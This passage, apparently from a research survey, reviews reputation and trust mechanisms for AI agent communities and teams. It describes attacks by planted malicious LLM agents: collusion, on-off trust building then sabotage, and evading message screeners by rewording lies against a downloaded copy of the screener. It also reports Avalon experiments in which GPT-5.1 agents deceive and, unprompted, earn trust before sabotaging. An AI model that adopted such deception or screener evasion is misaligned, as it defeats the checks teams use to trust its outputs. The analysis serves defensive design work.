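Here *w* is the smaller of *R* and 1, and an error is the squared distance from the truth. If the claim was false, the rater's influence falls to 0.02 + 0.02 × (0.25 − 1), or 0.005. If it was true, it rises to 0.025. A rater that keeps correctly settling claims that the forum had put at 50% reaches full influence after 18 of them. A rater gains no influence by repeating what the forum's estimate already reflects, because that doesn't reduce the error.

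Each identity starts with an influence of 0.02. Its influence grows when its ratings make the forum's estimates more accurate and shrinks when they make them less accurate, but can't go below zero. Over time, an identity can therefore add at most 0.02 more error than it removes. An attacker with 1,000 identities can do at most 20 units of net damage, where one unit is the error of a single estimate that is completely certain and completely wrong.

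The limit on damage still grows with the number of identities, so the forum has to keep the starting influence low. If it were 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the 1,000 identities could do at most 0.1 in net damage, but an honest newcomer would need 42 useful ratings to reach full influence, which is another form of dues.

The method also works only if the truth eventually becomes known. If nobody checks an accusation, the accuser's influence doesn't change. The limit also counts all errors equally, so a rater could be right about 18 trivial claims and then use its influence on one lie that ruins a business.

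Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, proved a related guarantee for users who repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. In the worst case, each honest user's loss grows more slowly than the number of dealings and doesn't depend on how many users there are. The guarantee covers every group of honest users at once, even if the groups have incompatible preferences.

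### What protection costs

The theorems still allow several defences, which a platform can combine. A simple one is to charge for each identity. At $10 per account, fifty fake accounts cost $500, which is enough to deter a swindle worth $300 but not one worth $1,000. Friedman and Resnick point out that fees also keep out honest participants who expect to gain little. Traupman mentions proposals to make newcomers do a computation or pass a CAPTCHA, a test for telling humans from programs. A CAPTCHA makes little sense in a community of AI agents, and a computation is easiest for those with the most computing power.

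A trusted authority could let newcomers in without fees or dues, but members would have to rely on its honesty and competence. It could exclude a competitor or give itself extra identities. AgentValve has no operator approving each payment, but its guarantee still assumes that the agents its designers trusted at the start are honest.

Scores calculated from each evaluator's viewpoint spread this power more widely, but the forum can no longer publish a single ranking, since two honest agents may correctly give the same seller different scores. An honest newcomer with no connections also scores zero, the same as an isolated fake account.

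An honest participant gets its stake back. To deter fraud, the stake multiplied by the chance of losing it has to exceed the gain from the fraud. If a fraud is worth $1,000 and the platform catches one in four, the stake has to be more than $4,000, and every honest agent has to tie up the same amount. Someone also has to decide who misbehaved. If that decision depends on votes, fake accounts could take an innocent agent's money as well as damage its reputation.

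A platform can also accept that some scores will be wrong and limit what they allow. It might cap payments to a seller, or refuse to let votes alone push an accusation to the top of a forum. The cap has to cover all of a party's identities combined, as AgentValve's does, or an attacker can multiply it by registering more of them. Honest agents that want to make a large deal then have to find other evidence to support it. Caps also protect money better than data, because a single small job may let an invoicing agent copy a client's entire supplier list.

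## Experiments that score agents within a team

An agent team avoids most problems with fake identities because one operator chooses its members. The operator still has to decide whose answers to believe, since a member may be incompetent or under an attacker's control. Several research groups have given agents or their messages trust scores and measured whether the team then made better decisions.

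### Dividing the credit for a shared answer

A team usually produces a single answer, so a scoring system has to work out which members deserve the credit or blame for it. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, start every agent with a credibility score of 0.5. The agents answer a question, exchange messages and may revise their answers. A coordinator, which is another language model, receives the answers along with the scores and writes the team's final answer. A judge, usually GPT-4o mini, rates the result from −1 to 1, and this reward changes each member's score:

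new score = old score × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

If the agents don't talk to each other, the system can calculate their contributions as Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint payoff. It works out what reward each possible subset of the team would have earned, then finds how much adding a given agent changes the reward on average. The number of subsets grows quickly with team size, from 32 for five agents to over a million for twenty. Conversation makes the calculation even harder, because an agent might have answered differently with different teammates. For teams that talk, the judge instead reads the whole conversation and estimates each member's contribution to the answer.

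As printed, the formula lowers the score of every agent that contributed to a wrong answer. The scores in the paper's two worked examples instead fit a version that first subtracts the average contribution, which is 0.2 in a team of five, and uses a learning rate of about 0.1. Under that version, an agent with no part in a wrong answer gains 2%, and an agent responsible for 40% of it loses 2%. An honest agent that failed to prevent a mistake can therefore still see its score rise relative to that of the liar that caused it.

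### Three liars among five

In the main tests, two agents were honest and the researchers told the other three to add subtle errors without being detected. All five ran on the same small open model, and six randomly drawn links determined who could talk to whom on each question. The table shows accuracy when the coordinator did not see the credibility scores and when it did.

| Model | School mathematics | Multiple-choice mathematics and statistics | Open research questions |
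|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5% → 47.5% | 20.5% → 35.5% | 1% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 6% → 12% | 12% → 21% | 72% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% → 75.5% | 17.5% → 43% | 42% → 59% |

The scores helped in all nine cases. In another arrangement, where agents spoke only to their neighbours in a chain, the scores mostly helped too, but Mistral's accuracy on research questions fell from 84% to 77%.

A minority can win under this system because a judge outside the vote decides which answers are correct. Suppose the three liars share the blame equally for every wrong answer, and the two honest agents get none. By the arithmetic of the worked examples, the honest agents' combined score exceeds the liars' after 13 wrong answers. Without a judge, the liars would outvote the honest agents on which answers were correct, and the liars' scores would rise.

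It is less clear how far the tests show this happening, because the liars were not very determined. Ebrahimi and colleagues noticed that honest agents sometimes talked them into the right answer. This probably explains why a plain majority vote, which should fail when most voters are liars, came second on the multiple-choice questions and beat credibility scoring on school mathematics. With credibility scoring, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions stayed near 31% as the number of liars among the five agents rose from one to four, but random guessing among four options would score 25%.

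The results also depend heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B as the judge instead of GPT-4o mini, Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. On programming problems, even GPT-4o mini often approved faulty code, although it had a reference solution and tests. A single agent solved 32% of those problems before talking to anyone, while teams with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%. The researchers acknowledge that if a judge is strong enough to fix this, it might make more sense to have it do the task.

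Preventing lying agents from talking to their teammates may sometimes improve results more than scoring them does. Without conversation, Llama agents got 54% of the school mathematics problems fully right with equal weights and 57.6% with credibility weights, compared with 47.5% for the team that talked and used scores. The two versions combined answers by different methods, so conversation may not account for the whole difference.

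### Scoring the message instead of the sender

A credibility score has no evidence behind it when an agent sends its first message, and it adapts slowly when an attacker takes over a reliable agent. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) score each message as it arrives. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's work on conversation, they check whether a message is factually accurate, logically consistent, relevant, unbiased, clear and well written. They assembled more than 20,000 messages, most of which fail exactly one of these six tests.

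A-Trust evaluates a message using a language model's attention weights, without asking the model for its opinion. As the model reads, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier pieces of text, and these weights determine how much each piece influences what the model computes next. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. A-Trust gives it the task, the earlier conversation and the new message, then records how much weight each head puts on the message. Averaging over the layers leaves 32 numbers. Six simple statistical classifiers, trained on the labelled messages, use these numbers to estimate six probabilities that something is wrong. If any probability passes its threshold, the system blocks the message.

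The method needs access to the internals of the model that reads the message, but not of the model that wrote it. A purchasing agent could therefore screen messages from agents whose workings it can't see. If the purchasing agent runs on a closed model, whose provider returns only text, its operator would have to run a second, open model as the screener. He and colleagues tested this arrangement using GPT-4o for the agents and Llama for the screener, and it worked about as well.

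The next table gives results for four fully connected Llama agents, one of them compromised, answering physics questions. The figures for the attack on messages in transit show refusals, because the attacker wanted the team to refuse the question. The other rows show wrong answers.

| Attack | No screening | With A-Trust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 42.6% |
| Altering messages in transit | 94.6% | 23.5% |
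| Giving an agent a malicious profile | 68.3% | 47.9% |
| Inserting errors into an agent's output | 74.5% | 49.1% |
| Planting misinformation | 63.9% | 46.8% |

The last three attacks added between 24 and 35 percentage points to the error rate without screening, and between four and seven with it. Asking a language model to rate the messages instead was slower and caught far fewer malicious ones. When nobody was attacking, screening reduced accuracy. The paper puts this loss below 2%, but its results show losses of up to 4.1 points, on programming tasks.

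The six classifiers vary in accuracy. The relevance classifier caught 99% of irrelevant messages and wrongly flagged 2% of the others. The factual accuracy classifier caught 91% of false messages but also flagged 33% of messages with no factual errors. For the main tests, He and colleagues therefore sent uncertain cases to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which checked them with a web search. Even so, the method is weakest on the messages that matter most for reputation. For example, "The invoicing agent copied its client's records on Tuesday" is clear, relevant and grammatical. If it is false, only the factual check can catch it, and a web search will find nothing about that client's records.

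A-Trust also keeps a history for each agent and removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This rule removed every attacker and no honest agent, but these attackers misbehaved constantly. At the detection rates in the physics tests, an agent that lied half the time would have about half of its messages flagged, so it would stay on the team.

He and colleagues discuss attackers that know about the screening but did not test any. They consider it unrealistic that an attacker could test messages against the scores, because the system sits inside the team. That seems too confident, since anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and the researchers released their code and training data. An attacker could build a copy of the system and reword a lie until it passed.

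### Overriding a good record

*MiniRep* combines the two approaches by keeping a history for each agent and also examining its current answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed it for debates, in which several agents answer the same question and a system combines their answers. They argue that earlier schemes, including Lou, Hu and colleagues' DRF, which filters agents by reputation, assume that honest behaviour eventually shows up as good outcomes. In a debate, the visible outcome is the combined answer, which can look reasonable and still be wrong.

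The researchers listed seven attacks. They adapted five from the literature on reputation systems and two from software testing, where engineers plant small faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them.

| Attack | What the malicious agents do |
|---|---|
| Random coordinated | Submit the same randomly chosen wrong answer |
| Optimised coordinated | Search for the wrong answer most likely to change the result |
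| Diverse collusion | Give different arguments for the same wrong conclusion |
| On-off | Behave well for 30 tasks, then attack on every task |
| Adaptive | Behave well for 30 tasks, then let only some members attack at a time |
| Arithmetic operator | Change one operation in an otherwise honest solution |
| Boundary value | Change one limit or constant in an otherwise honest solution |

Diverse collusion resembles the false audit on Microsoft's platform. The on-off attack exploits how slowly the plain beta score adjusts when an agent's behaviour changes.

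MiniRep multiplies an agent's historical weight by

exp(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

Quality and risk are scores between 0 and 1 for the current answer. Suppose three malicious agents have each earned a weight of 3, and seven honest agents each have a weight of 1. On history alone, the malicious agents win 9 to 7. If the quality of their answers falls 0.4 below the median, their combined weight drops to 2.7 and they lose, even if nothing else looks suspicious. If the system also blocks an answer, it sets the risk to at least 0.9 and divides the weight by another 100. An answer of average quality then has less than one hundred-thousandth of its author's historical weight.

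A block restricts the agent for at least three more tasks. The record of recent quality also carries over to later tasks, and it falls quickly after a bad answer but rises slowly after a good one. The beta formula's forgetting factor applies equally to good and bad answers.

All of this depends on measuring quality before anyone knows the right answer. Most of the quality score normally comes from a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) that the researchers trained to recognise correct answers. The rest comes mainly from how well the answer agrees with the others. A second small model estimates risk from signs such as disagreement or a false claim of consensus.

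Zhang and colleagues tested ten agents, three of them malicious, on 100 tasks of each kind. They ran the seven attacks with four mixtures of models and four choices of which agents were malicious. They compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including a plain majority vote, the beta formula and a version of EigenTrust. The table shows accuracy averaged over all these conditions for MiniRep and for the best other method in each case.

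| Task | Best rival, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best rival, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling emotions | 21.5% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 21.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 59.3% | 66.8% | 54.4% | 62.0% |
| Programming | 79.5% | 77.8% | 77.9% | 78.2% |

The mathematics result is weak evidence that MiniRep resists attack, although it looks like the strongest result. When agents misbehaved, MiniRep lost 4.8 points and the beta formula lost 0.9. MiniRep's lead over the beta formula fell from 11.5 points without an attack to 7.6 with one, so the lead must come largely from picking better answers among honest agents. The emotion-labelling result is better evidence of resistance, since a plain majority vote lost 7.8 points under attack and MiniRep lost 0.6, but MiniRep also combined the answers by a different rule for that task. In programming, under the on-off and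 adaptive attacks, which exploit a good record, MiniRep beat its best rival by one to three tasks in a hundred in five of eight conditions and tied in two.

The comparison also does not show how much MiniRep's history adds, because none of the seven rivals had the same verifier and no memory. MiniRep consulted the trained verifier before choosing an answer, while the rivals that keep scores received its assessment only afterwards. The verifier's training also included five of the seven attacks. MiniRep is meant for debates, but the agents in these tests never exchanged messages, so Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it copes with persuasion.

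### Agents that share a model

Voting helps a group because its members usually make different mistakes. Suppose three agents each get 20% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10% of questions. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong on 20%, no better than one agent alone.

Agents that run on the same language model are probably closer to the second case. They share parameters learned from the same training data, so a trick question that fools one is likely to fool the others, even without an attacker or any communication between the agents. An attacker can exploit this, since a message that deceives one agent has a good chance of deceiving every agent on that model.

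MiniRep treats agents on the same model as a clone group. When it measures agreement between answers, each group counts as one source of evidence. It also limits a group's total weight. If *m* members have equal weight, together they count for at most

1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1)

times the weight of one. Three clones count as 1.11 agents, and a hundred count as 2.35. The system also tries to draw the seven answers it uses from at least three groups, with no more than three answers from any one of them. Zhang and colleagues compared complete systems, so their results don't show how much the cap contributed, and 0.15 is a setting they chose, not a measured rate of shared error.

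Such a cap suits questions that every agent answers by reasoning from the same information, but it suits witness reports less well. If a hundred clients' agents each report that the invoicing agent overcharged them, they are describing a hundred separate dealings, and it would be wrong to count them as 2.35 witnesses just because they run on the same popular model. Some discount is reasonable because they might all misread an invoice in the same way, but whether they observed different events matters most.

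The label is also only a rough guide to which agents will make the same errors. Two agents on the same model can have different tools and instructions, and models from different companies can share errors if they were trained on similar data. MiniRep also assumes that the system knows which model each agent uses. Zhang and colleagues consider this reasonable in a managed setting, where a registry can list the model. In an open setting, the registry may contain only what each agent's principal chose to enter, and an attacker with three clones would enter a different model for each.

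### A separate score for each skill

Scoring an agent separately for each skill can show that a good scheduling agent is a poor accuser, but it leaves less evidence for each score. In *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, Xia and Wang (2026) studied when separate scores are worthwhile and whether an agent's record in one skill should count towards its score in another.

In simulations, a single overall score was good enough when agents were similar, since the best agent at one skill was then usually a good choice for the rest. When agents differed and the system had many outcomes for each skill, fully separate scores worked well. Borrowing evidence from related skills helped only when agents differed a lot, evidence was scarce and the skills were correlated. With one outcome per skill and large differences between agents, the agents chosen using separate scores fell short of the best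 agent by 0.176 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Borrowing reduced the shortfall to 0.107. When the skills were unrelated, borrowing by a fixed rule made the choices slightly worse.

The researchers then analysed published logs of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps such as a phone, a notebook and a payment service. A program checks whether each task succeeded. The best single agent completed 48.8% of 168 tasks, and choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2%. The best agents for payments and for music both ran on GPT-4o but used different surrounding software, so knowing the model would not have been enough to choose between them.

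The gain from choosing an agent for each app is small and may be partly luck. Xia and Wang chose the best agent for each app on the same tasks they used to measure the gain, so choosing by app was very unlikely to score worse than using one agent for everything. The gain on a graded score was 0.04 on the first set of tasks and 0.01 on a harder set.

Borrowing also gives an attacker a way in. The researchers' preferred setting counts evidence from a related skill at a tenth of its normal weight:

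score = (direct successes + 0.1 × related successes) / (direct attempts + 0.1 × related attempts)

Suppose a platform treats arranging meetings and making accusations as related skills, so each meeting counts toward an agent's score as an accuser with a weight of 0.1. The scheduling agent has arranged 90 meetings without a mistake but has never had an accusation checked. Its score as an accuser is 9/9, or a perfect 1. The small weight doesn't lower the score because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Limiting how many easy tasks an agent may do doesn't help either, since a single successful meeting gives 0.1/0.1, which is also 1.

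Xia and Wang added an attacker with a perfect record in note-taking and no record in phone tasks to the AppWorld data. The system sent it the phone tasks, and the shortfall from the best available agent rose from 0 to 0.94. The attack still worked when the system used a record in one skill to judge another only if the two were correlated in the data, because note-taking and phone use were correlated among honest agents. The attacker didn't have to lie about its record, so checking that its past successes were genuine would not have exposed it.

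The only defence that worked was to lend no evidence to an agent with no direct attempts at the skill. This reduced the shortfall to 0, but it also withholds help from honest newcomers, which have the least evidence of their own. An attacker can get around it by making one attempt and failing. For example, the scheduling agent with 90 meetings and one false accusation would score 9/10 as an accuser. In the AppWorld test, an attacker with one deliberate failure won back the phone tasks after 64 successes at note-taking. An attacker with two failures had not won them back after 64 successes, when Xia and Wang stopped, but their formula implies that 128 would have been enough. An agent could collect those quickly through speed washing.

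### What a community would have to supply

The operator of a team can stop a member from leaving and coming back under another name. In the example with three liars and two honest agents, the honest agents' combined score overtook the liars' after 13 wrong answers, when each honest agent had about 0.65 and each liar had 0.42. If the liars could then register again at the starting score of 0.5, their combined score would be 1.5, against 1.29 for the honest pair, and they would regain control.

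With open registration, an attacker could also use MiniRep's cap on clones to reduce the weight of honest agents. When a group exceeds its limit, the system reduces all its members' weights in proportion. Three honest agents on one model count for 1.11 in total. If an attacker adds 97 agents on the same model and they reach the same individual weight, the whole group counts for 2.35, and the three honest agents' share falls to 0.07. Xia and Wang do allow an attacker to register, and found that a new agent with one success could capture a skill.

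A team's scoring system also has access to the task the members are working on. MiniRep can compare the answers of ten agents because they all received the same mathematics problem. On a forum, agents post about different things, and perhaps only one of them claims to have seen the invoicing agent transfer the records. The others have nothing of their own to compare with the accusation, so they could add only an opinion about the accuser. Forum posts also don't all pass through a coordinator, so agents can still read and repeat a post that a scoring system gives no weight.

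A judge is the hardest thing to supply. For this, these experiments used questions with known answers, programs that test results, or models trained on labelled examples. Xia and Wang restrict their method to outcomes that a program can check and exclude services such as writing and translation, where the only evidence may be a client's opinion. An accusation of theft can also have a definite answer, but a judge may be unable to get the logs needed to settle it.

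A community with a reliable judge for every claim would hardly need to score its agents. Scores are more useful where someone can check only some claims, because the results can help others decide how far to believe the rest. A forum where agents report faults in public software might work this way, since anyone can try to reproduce a fault. But learning would be slow if someone checked only one post in ten, because the 13 wrong answers in the example would become about 130 false posts before the honest agents took the lead.

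## Experiments with gossip and reputation in simulated agent societies

The operator scores the agents in a team, but members of a community have to score each other, by remembering how others treated them and by talking among themselves. To test whether this keeps agents honest, researchers have built small simulated societies around social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats.

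### How much members must know about each other

Nowak and Sigmund's condition is *q* > *c*/*b*, where *q* is the chance of knowing a partner's record, *c* is the cost of giving help and *b* is the benefit of receiving it. To derive it, suppose honest members help everyone except known cheats. In each round, an honest member among other honest members gives help once and receives it once, so it gains *b* − *c*. A cheat gives no help and receives it only from partners that don't know its record, so it gains *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Honest members do better than cheats if *b* − *c* > *b*(1 − *q*), which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

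*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and its partner gains 2. In a community playing this game, honest members do better than cheats only if members know each other's records more than half the time. If they know 60% of records, an honest member gains 1 point per round from helping and being helped, while a cheat, helped only by partners who don't know its record, gains 0.8. If they know only 40%, the cheat gains 1.2.

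This assumes that the records are true. Suppose that a share *e* of the known records is wrong, so that some honest members look like cheats and some cheats look honest. If nobody blames a member for refusing a partner with a bad record, the same comparison gives

*q* > *c* / (*b*(1 − 2*e*) + *ce*)

With one record in five wrong, members in the example must know records 71% of the time instead of 50%. With one in three wrong, cheaters do as well as honest members even if everyone has a record. Gossip can therefore harm a community if it spreads more records but makes them less accurate.

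### Selfish agents with accurate records

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether true records are enough to make agents cooperate. Their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points. Without records, the newer models cheated almost every time, and only GPT-4o often cooperated.

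In the reputation tests, agents met a random partner each round, and there was always an 80% chance of another round. In one version, agents saw what their partner had done in the last three rounds. In another, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The extra information should help, because an agent's record alone shows that it refused to cooperate but not whether its partner deserved it.

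The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% means everyone cheats and 100% means everyone cooperates. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers do best if both name a high price, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other.

| Game | No records | Partner's record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 41% | 36% |
| Public goods | 3% | 17% | 10% |
| Traveller's dilemma | 6% | 4% | 2% |
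| Trust game | 9% | 67% | 43% |
| Average | 7% | 32% | 23% |

Reputation was the weakest remedy in the study. The average rose to 59% when players faced the same partner repeatedly, to 70% when a trusted third party could act for them, and to 80% when contracts moved points between them.

The result was poor even though every agent had its partner's true recent record after the first round and the incentive to cooperate was large enough in principle. Cheating a cooperative partner in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point immediately. If later partners cheat in return for as long as they can see the offence, the cheater loses an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points. Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be stable under rules like these, but universal cheating can be stable too, so an accurate record doesn't guarantee cooperation.

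How the agents used the records may explain why many groups got stuck. When a partner had just cheated, they cheated 80% to 100% of the time, which fits the theory. But they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. If a good record doesn't lead to better treatment, a selfish agent has little reason to build one. However, agents lacked records only in the first round, so part of this difference may be because agents grew more cautious as the game went on.

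The agents also cooperated less when another round was more likely, even though a good reputation should then be worth more. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, cooperation fell from 54% to 32% as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. The researchers ran each combination only three times, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they provide no evidence that agents cooperated to protect their reputations.

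### Ratings, gossip and a choice of partners

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, got far more cooperation from a system called RepuNet, which had 20 agents with fixed names, mostly running on GPT-4o mini. The researchers described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic.

After each encounter, an agent rates its partner and rates itself as it thinks others see it. Each rating combines a short description with a number from −1 to 1. Agents are prompted to consider trustworthiness, willingness to help and competence. The language model updates a rating from the old one and an account of the latest encounter, whereas the beta score is calculated with a formula.

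The agent then decides whether to gossip, based on its personality and how satisfied it was with its partner's conduct. If it does, it picks a listener from its network. The listener summarises the gossip and rates its credibility on a five-point scale, considering the gossiper's reputation and how much earlier gossip the listener found hard to believe. The listener then revises its rating of the agent being discussed, following instructions to trust credible gossip more.

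Ratings also determine who deals with whom. A link means that one agent is willing to deal with another again, and agents start with none. After meeting a partner, an agent decides whether to form or keep a link to it. Gossip can persuade an agent to cut an existing link, but not to form one with an agent it has never met. A false accusation could therefore make an agent lose a partner immediately, but false praise could not help it gain one until the two had met.

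Ren and colleagues ran three scenarios:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two cheats earn 1 each. A lone cheat earns 5 and its victim nothing.
- In an energy programme, residents decide whether to put up with some inconvenience to reduce their community's electricity use. They talk to each other and can change their decision every five rounds.
- In an investment game, one agent proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If another agent hands over money, the money doubles, and the first agent can honour the agreed division or break it.

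The next table gives the rates of cooperation, participation and successful investment over the last five rounds, averaged across five runs.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy programme | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full RepuNet | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Altruistic personalities alone can't explain the high rates. Even if the ten altruists in the prisoner's dilemma had always cooperated, the ten self-interested agents would have had to cooperate about 86% of the time to produce them. Without RepuNet, most of the altruists must have defected too. RepuNet also raised cooperation from 10% to 95% on Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut off agents with poor reputations.

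Gossip added only two to four percentage points to what ratings achieved alone. The 20 agents met repeatedly, so each could learn a lot from its own dealings. On a large forum where most pairs have never met, gossip would add more, and false gossip would be harder to check against experience.

It is less clear that the ratings worked by giving agents an incentive. After every encounter, the prompts had each agent assess its own trustworthiness and willingness to help, which might make a language model more cooperative even if no other agent acted on the ratings. Ren and colleagues removed self-ratings and peer ratings together, so their results don't separate this effect from the incentive to keep partners. A version that kept only the self-ratings would help settle the question.

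The same uncertainty affects any comparison with *CoopEval*, where cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma reached only 41%. Tewolde and colleagues made all their agents selfish, assigned partners at random and asked for no self-assessment. Agents in RepuNet could leave a cheat and return to a partner they liked. Choosing partners may make reputation effective, because it lets honest agents avoid bad partners without cheating anyone. No one has tested this by changing only how partners are assigned.

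### False gossip was not tested

Ren and colleagues did not test false gossip. They did not instruct any agent to lie about another, and they do not report whether listeners' credibility ratings distinguished true stories from false ones. Some agents may have exaggerated on their own, but the results do not include how often. When they write that dishonesty destroyed the network in the investment game, they mean that agents broke agreements, not that agents lied about each other.

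The gossip was also unusually positive (about 90% in the energy programme), and agents that others talked about more had better reputations. The models are capable of useful criticism, since live agents have warned each other about an attacker unprompted. But most residents in this scenario joined the programme, so there was little to complain about. The result is weak evidence of how agents would gossip after a theft, or how a listener would treat a malicious story.

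RepuNet's credibility check also has a flaw in how it uses reputation. A listener trusts gossip more when the gossiper has a good reputation, but an agent can earn one just by cooperating in the game, even if its gossip is unreliable. The listener's record of doubtful gossip would help only if the listener had recognised earlier lies.

### Repeated games with liars

In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, Ellawela (2026) studied GPT-5.1 agents that lie to each other while playing The Resistance: Avalon, a game of hidden roles. In the five-player version, three good players try to complete missions and two evil players try to sabotage them. The evil players know who is evil, but most good players don't. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and the players discuss the proposal and vote on it. An evil player on the team can then secretly make the mission fail. Ellawela told the evil players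 to deceive the others while appearing trustworthy.

After each game, the players learned each other's roles and wrote notes about each other, which they carried into later games. Over 50 games with the same five players, agents cited past conduct 105 times in their discussions. From game 21 onwards, the two players with the most favourable notes took 150 places on approved teams, 46% more than the 103 taken by the two with the least favourable notes. The difference was still 38% when Ellawela left out cases where leaders had chosen themselves.

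This is a correlation among four players, and the preference may have been a mistake. The game assigned roles at random each time, so an agent that had been good in past games was no more likely to be good in the next one. Old notes could help players recognise how someone behaves when lying, but they gave no reason to trust anyone before play began. One agent, Bob, warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". Players described Bob after learning his role, calling him "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. An agent that drew more good roles by chance would therefore probably have collected more praise.

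Memory may have helped the good players a little. In matched sets of 60 games with five to ten players, evil teams won 48 when agents had no memory of past games and 40 when they did, a difference that could be due to chance.

With more reasoning, the evil players also seemed more likely to let an early mission succeed to gain trust, then sabotage a later one. They did this in 9 of 12 games when Ellawela set the model's reasoning effort to medium or high, compared with 27 of 76 games at low effort. The samples are small, and the tactic was slightly less common at high effort than at medium. It matches the on-off attack on trust scores, and the agents used it without specific instructions to do so. If stronger reasoning does encourage this tactic, a short record of good conduct will become weaker evidence of honesty.

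### Why a closed group with fixed names is a favourable case

A simulation can show how a model responds when its instructions describe an incentive. Agents that make poor use of true records in a small game are unlikely to do better with rumours on an open forum. Good results are harder to generalise, because each of these studies removed some of the difficulties that make reputation unreliable in a real community.

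None of these experiments put a deliberate lie into the agents' records of each other. The agents in *CoopEval* saw true histories and exchanged no gossip. Ellawela's evil players lied during a game, but everyone learned the truth when it ended and could correct their notes. Forums have no point at which everyone learns the truth. The smear on Microsoft's platform is therefore still the better evidence that agents can also spread lies through the channel they use to warn each other.

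Fixed names matter even more. Under the condition *q* > *c*/*b*, a cheat is deterred by the chance that partners know its own record, and that chance falls to zero if it can return under a free new identity after each offence. Cheats on a forum might therefore have no reason to behave even if the records of 95% of members are known. In a closed group of 20, a bad rating stays with the agent that earned it, and no participant can post under more than one name.

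Incentives also affect agents more directly in these simulations than they would on a real platform. A simulated player sees its points and can change its behaviour in the next round, while real losses fall on the principal, who may react only later. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a similar pressure by having users gradually move to models that earned more points. With repeated play, third parties or contracts, the surviving mix of models cooperated almost completely. The researchers couldn't apply the method to reputation, because it requires payoffs from fixed match-ups and players in the reputation games kept changing partners. It is therefore still untested whether principals acting in their own interest would make reputation work better.

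## Measurements of deployed reputation systems

A public registry is open to anyone who can pay a transaction fee, unlike the small closed groups in the simulations. If the registry runs on a blockchain, researchers can download every rating. Most of the evidence concerns ERC-8004, an agent registry standard that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026.

### How ERC-8004 records agents and ratings

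De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three registries to help agents from different organisations find and trust each other:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a registration file, which describes the agent and its services.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job.

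*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the standard on Ethereum and two blockchains with lower fees, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, up to 13 May 2026. It found no validation registry in operation, so feedback was the only evidence of conduct the system offered.

A feedback record lists the rated agent, the client's wallet, a number and up to two tags, such as "quality" or "uptime". The client can add a link to a file with further details, such as proof of payment. The agent's owner can reply.

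The registry doesn't keep an official score for each agent. To get a score, a program submits a list of clients, and optionally a tag, and receives the unweighted mean of their ratings. The list can't be empty, and the specification warns that averaging everybody's ratings invites Sybil attacks. A purchasing agent could list only clients it trusts, but if it knows none of the invoicing agent's clients, it has to include strangers or go without a score.

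The registry lets anyone rate an agent except the agent's owner or authorised operator. It enforces this by comparing wallet addresses, so an owner can get around the rule by rating from a second wallet with a little money in it.

Earlier drafts were stricter about feedback. In De Rossi and colleagues' version, an agent that accepted a task had to authorise the client to leave feedback. Another draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, required a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100. Under either draft, the scheduling agent could not have rated the invoicing agent unless it had been a client. But the invoicing agent could have authorised ten wallets of its own, and it might have turned away clients that seemed likely to complain. The deployed version removes the rated agent's control over who reviews it, so strangers can rate it.

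### Registered agents and working agents

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service. Xiong and colleagues counted a file as valid only if it contained the exact identifier given in the standard, so some agents that failed the test may still work. On Base, a quarter of agents had a retrievable file that didn't comply. Listing a service also doesn't show that anyone uses it. A single template, describing a trading agent "with on-chain reputation", accounts for 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC.

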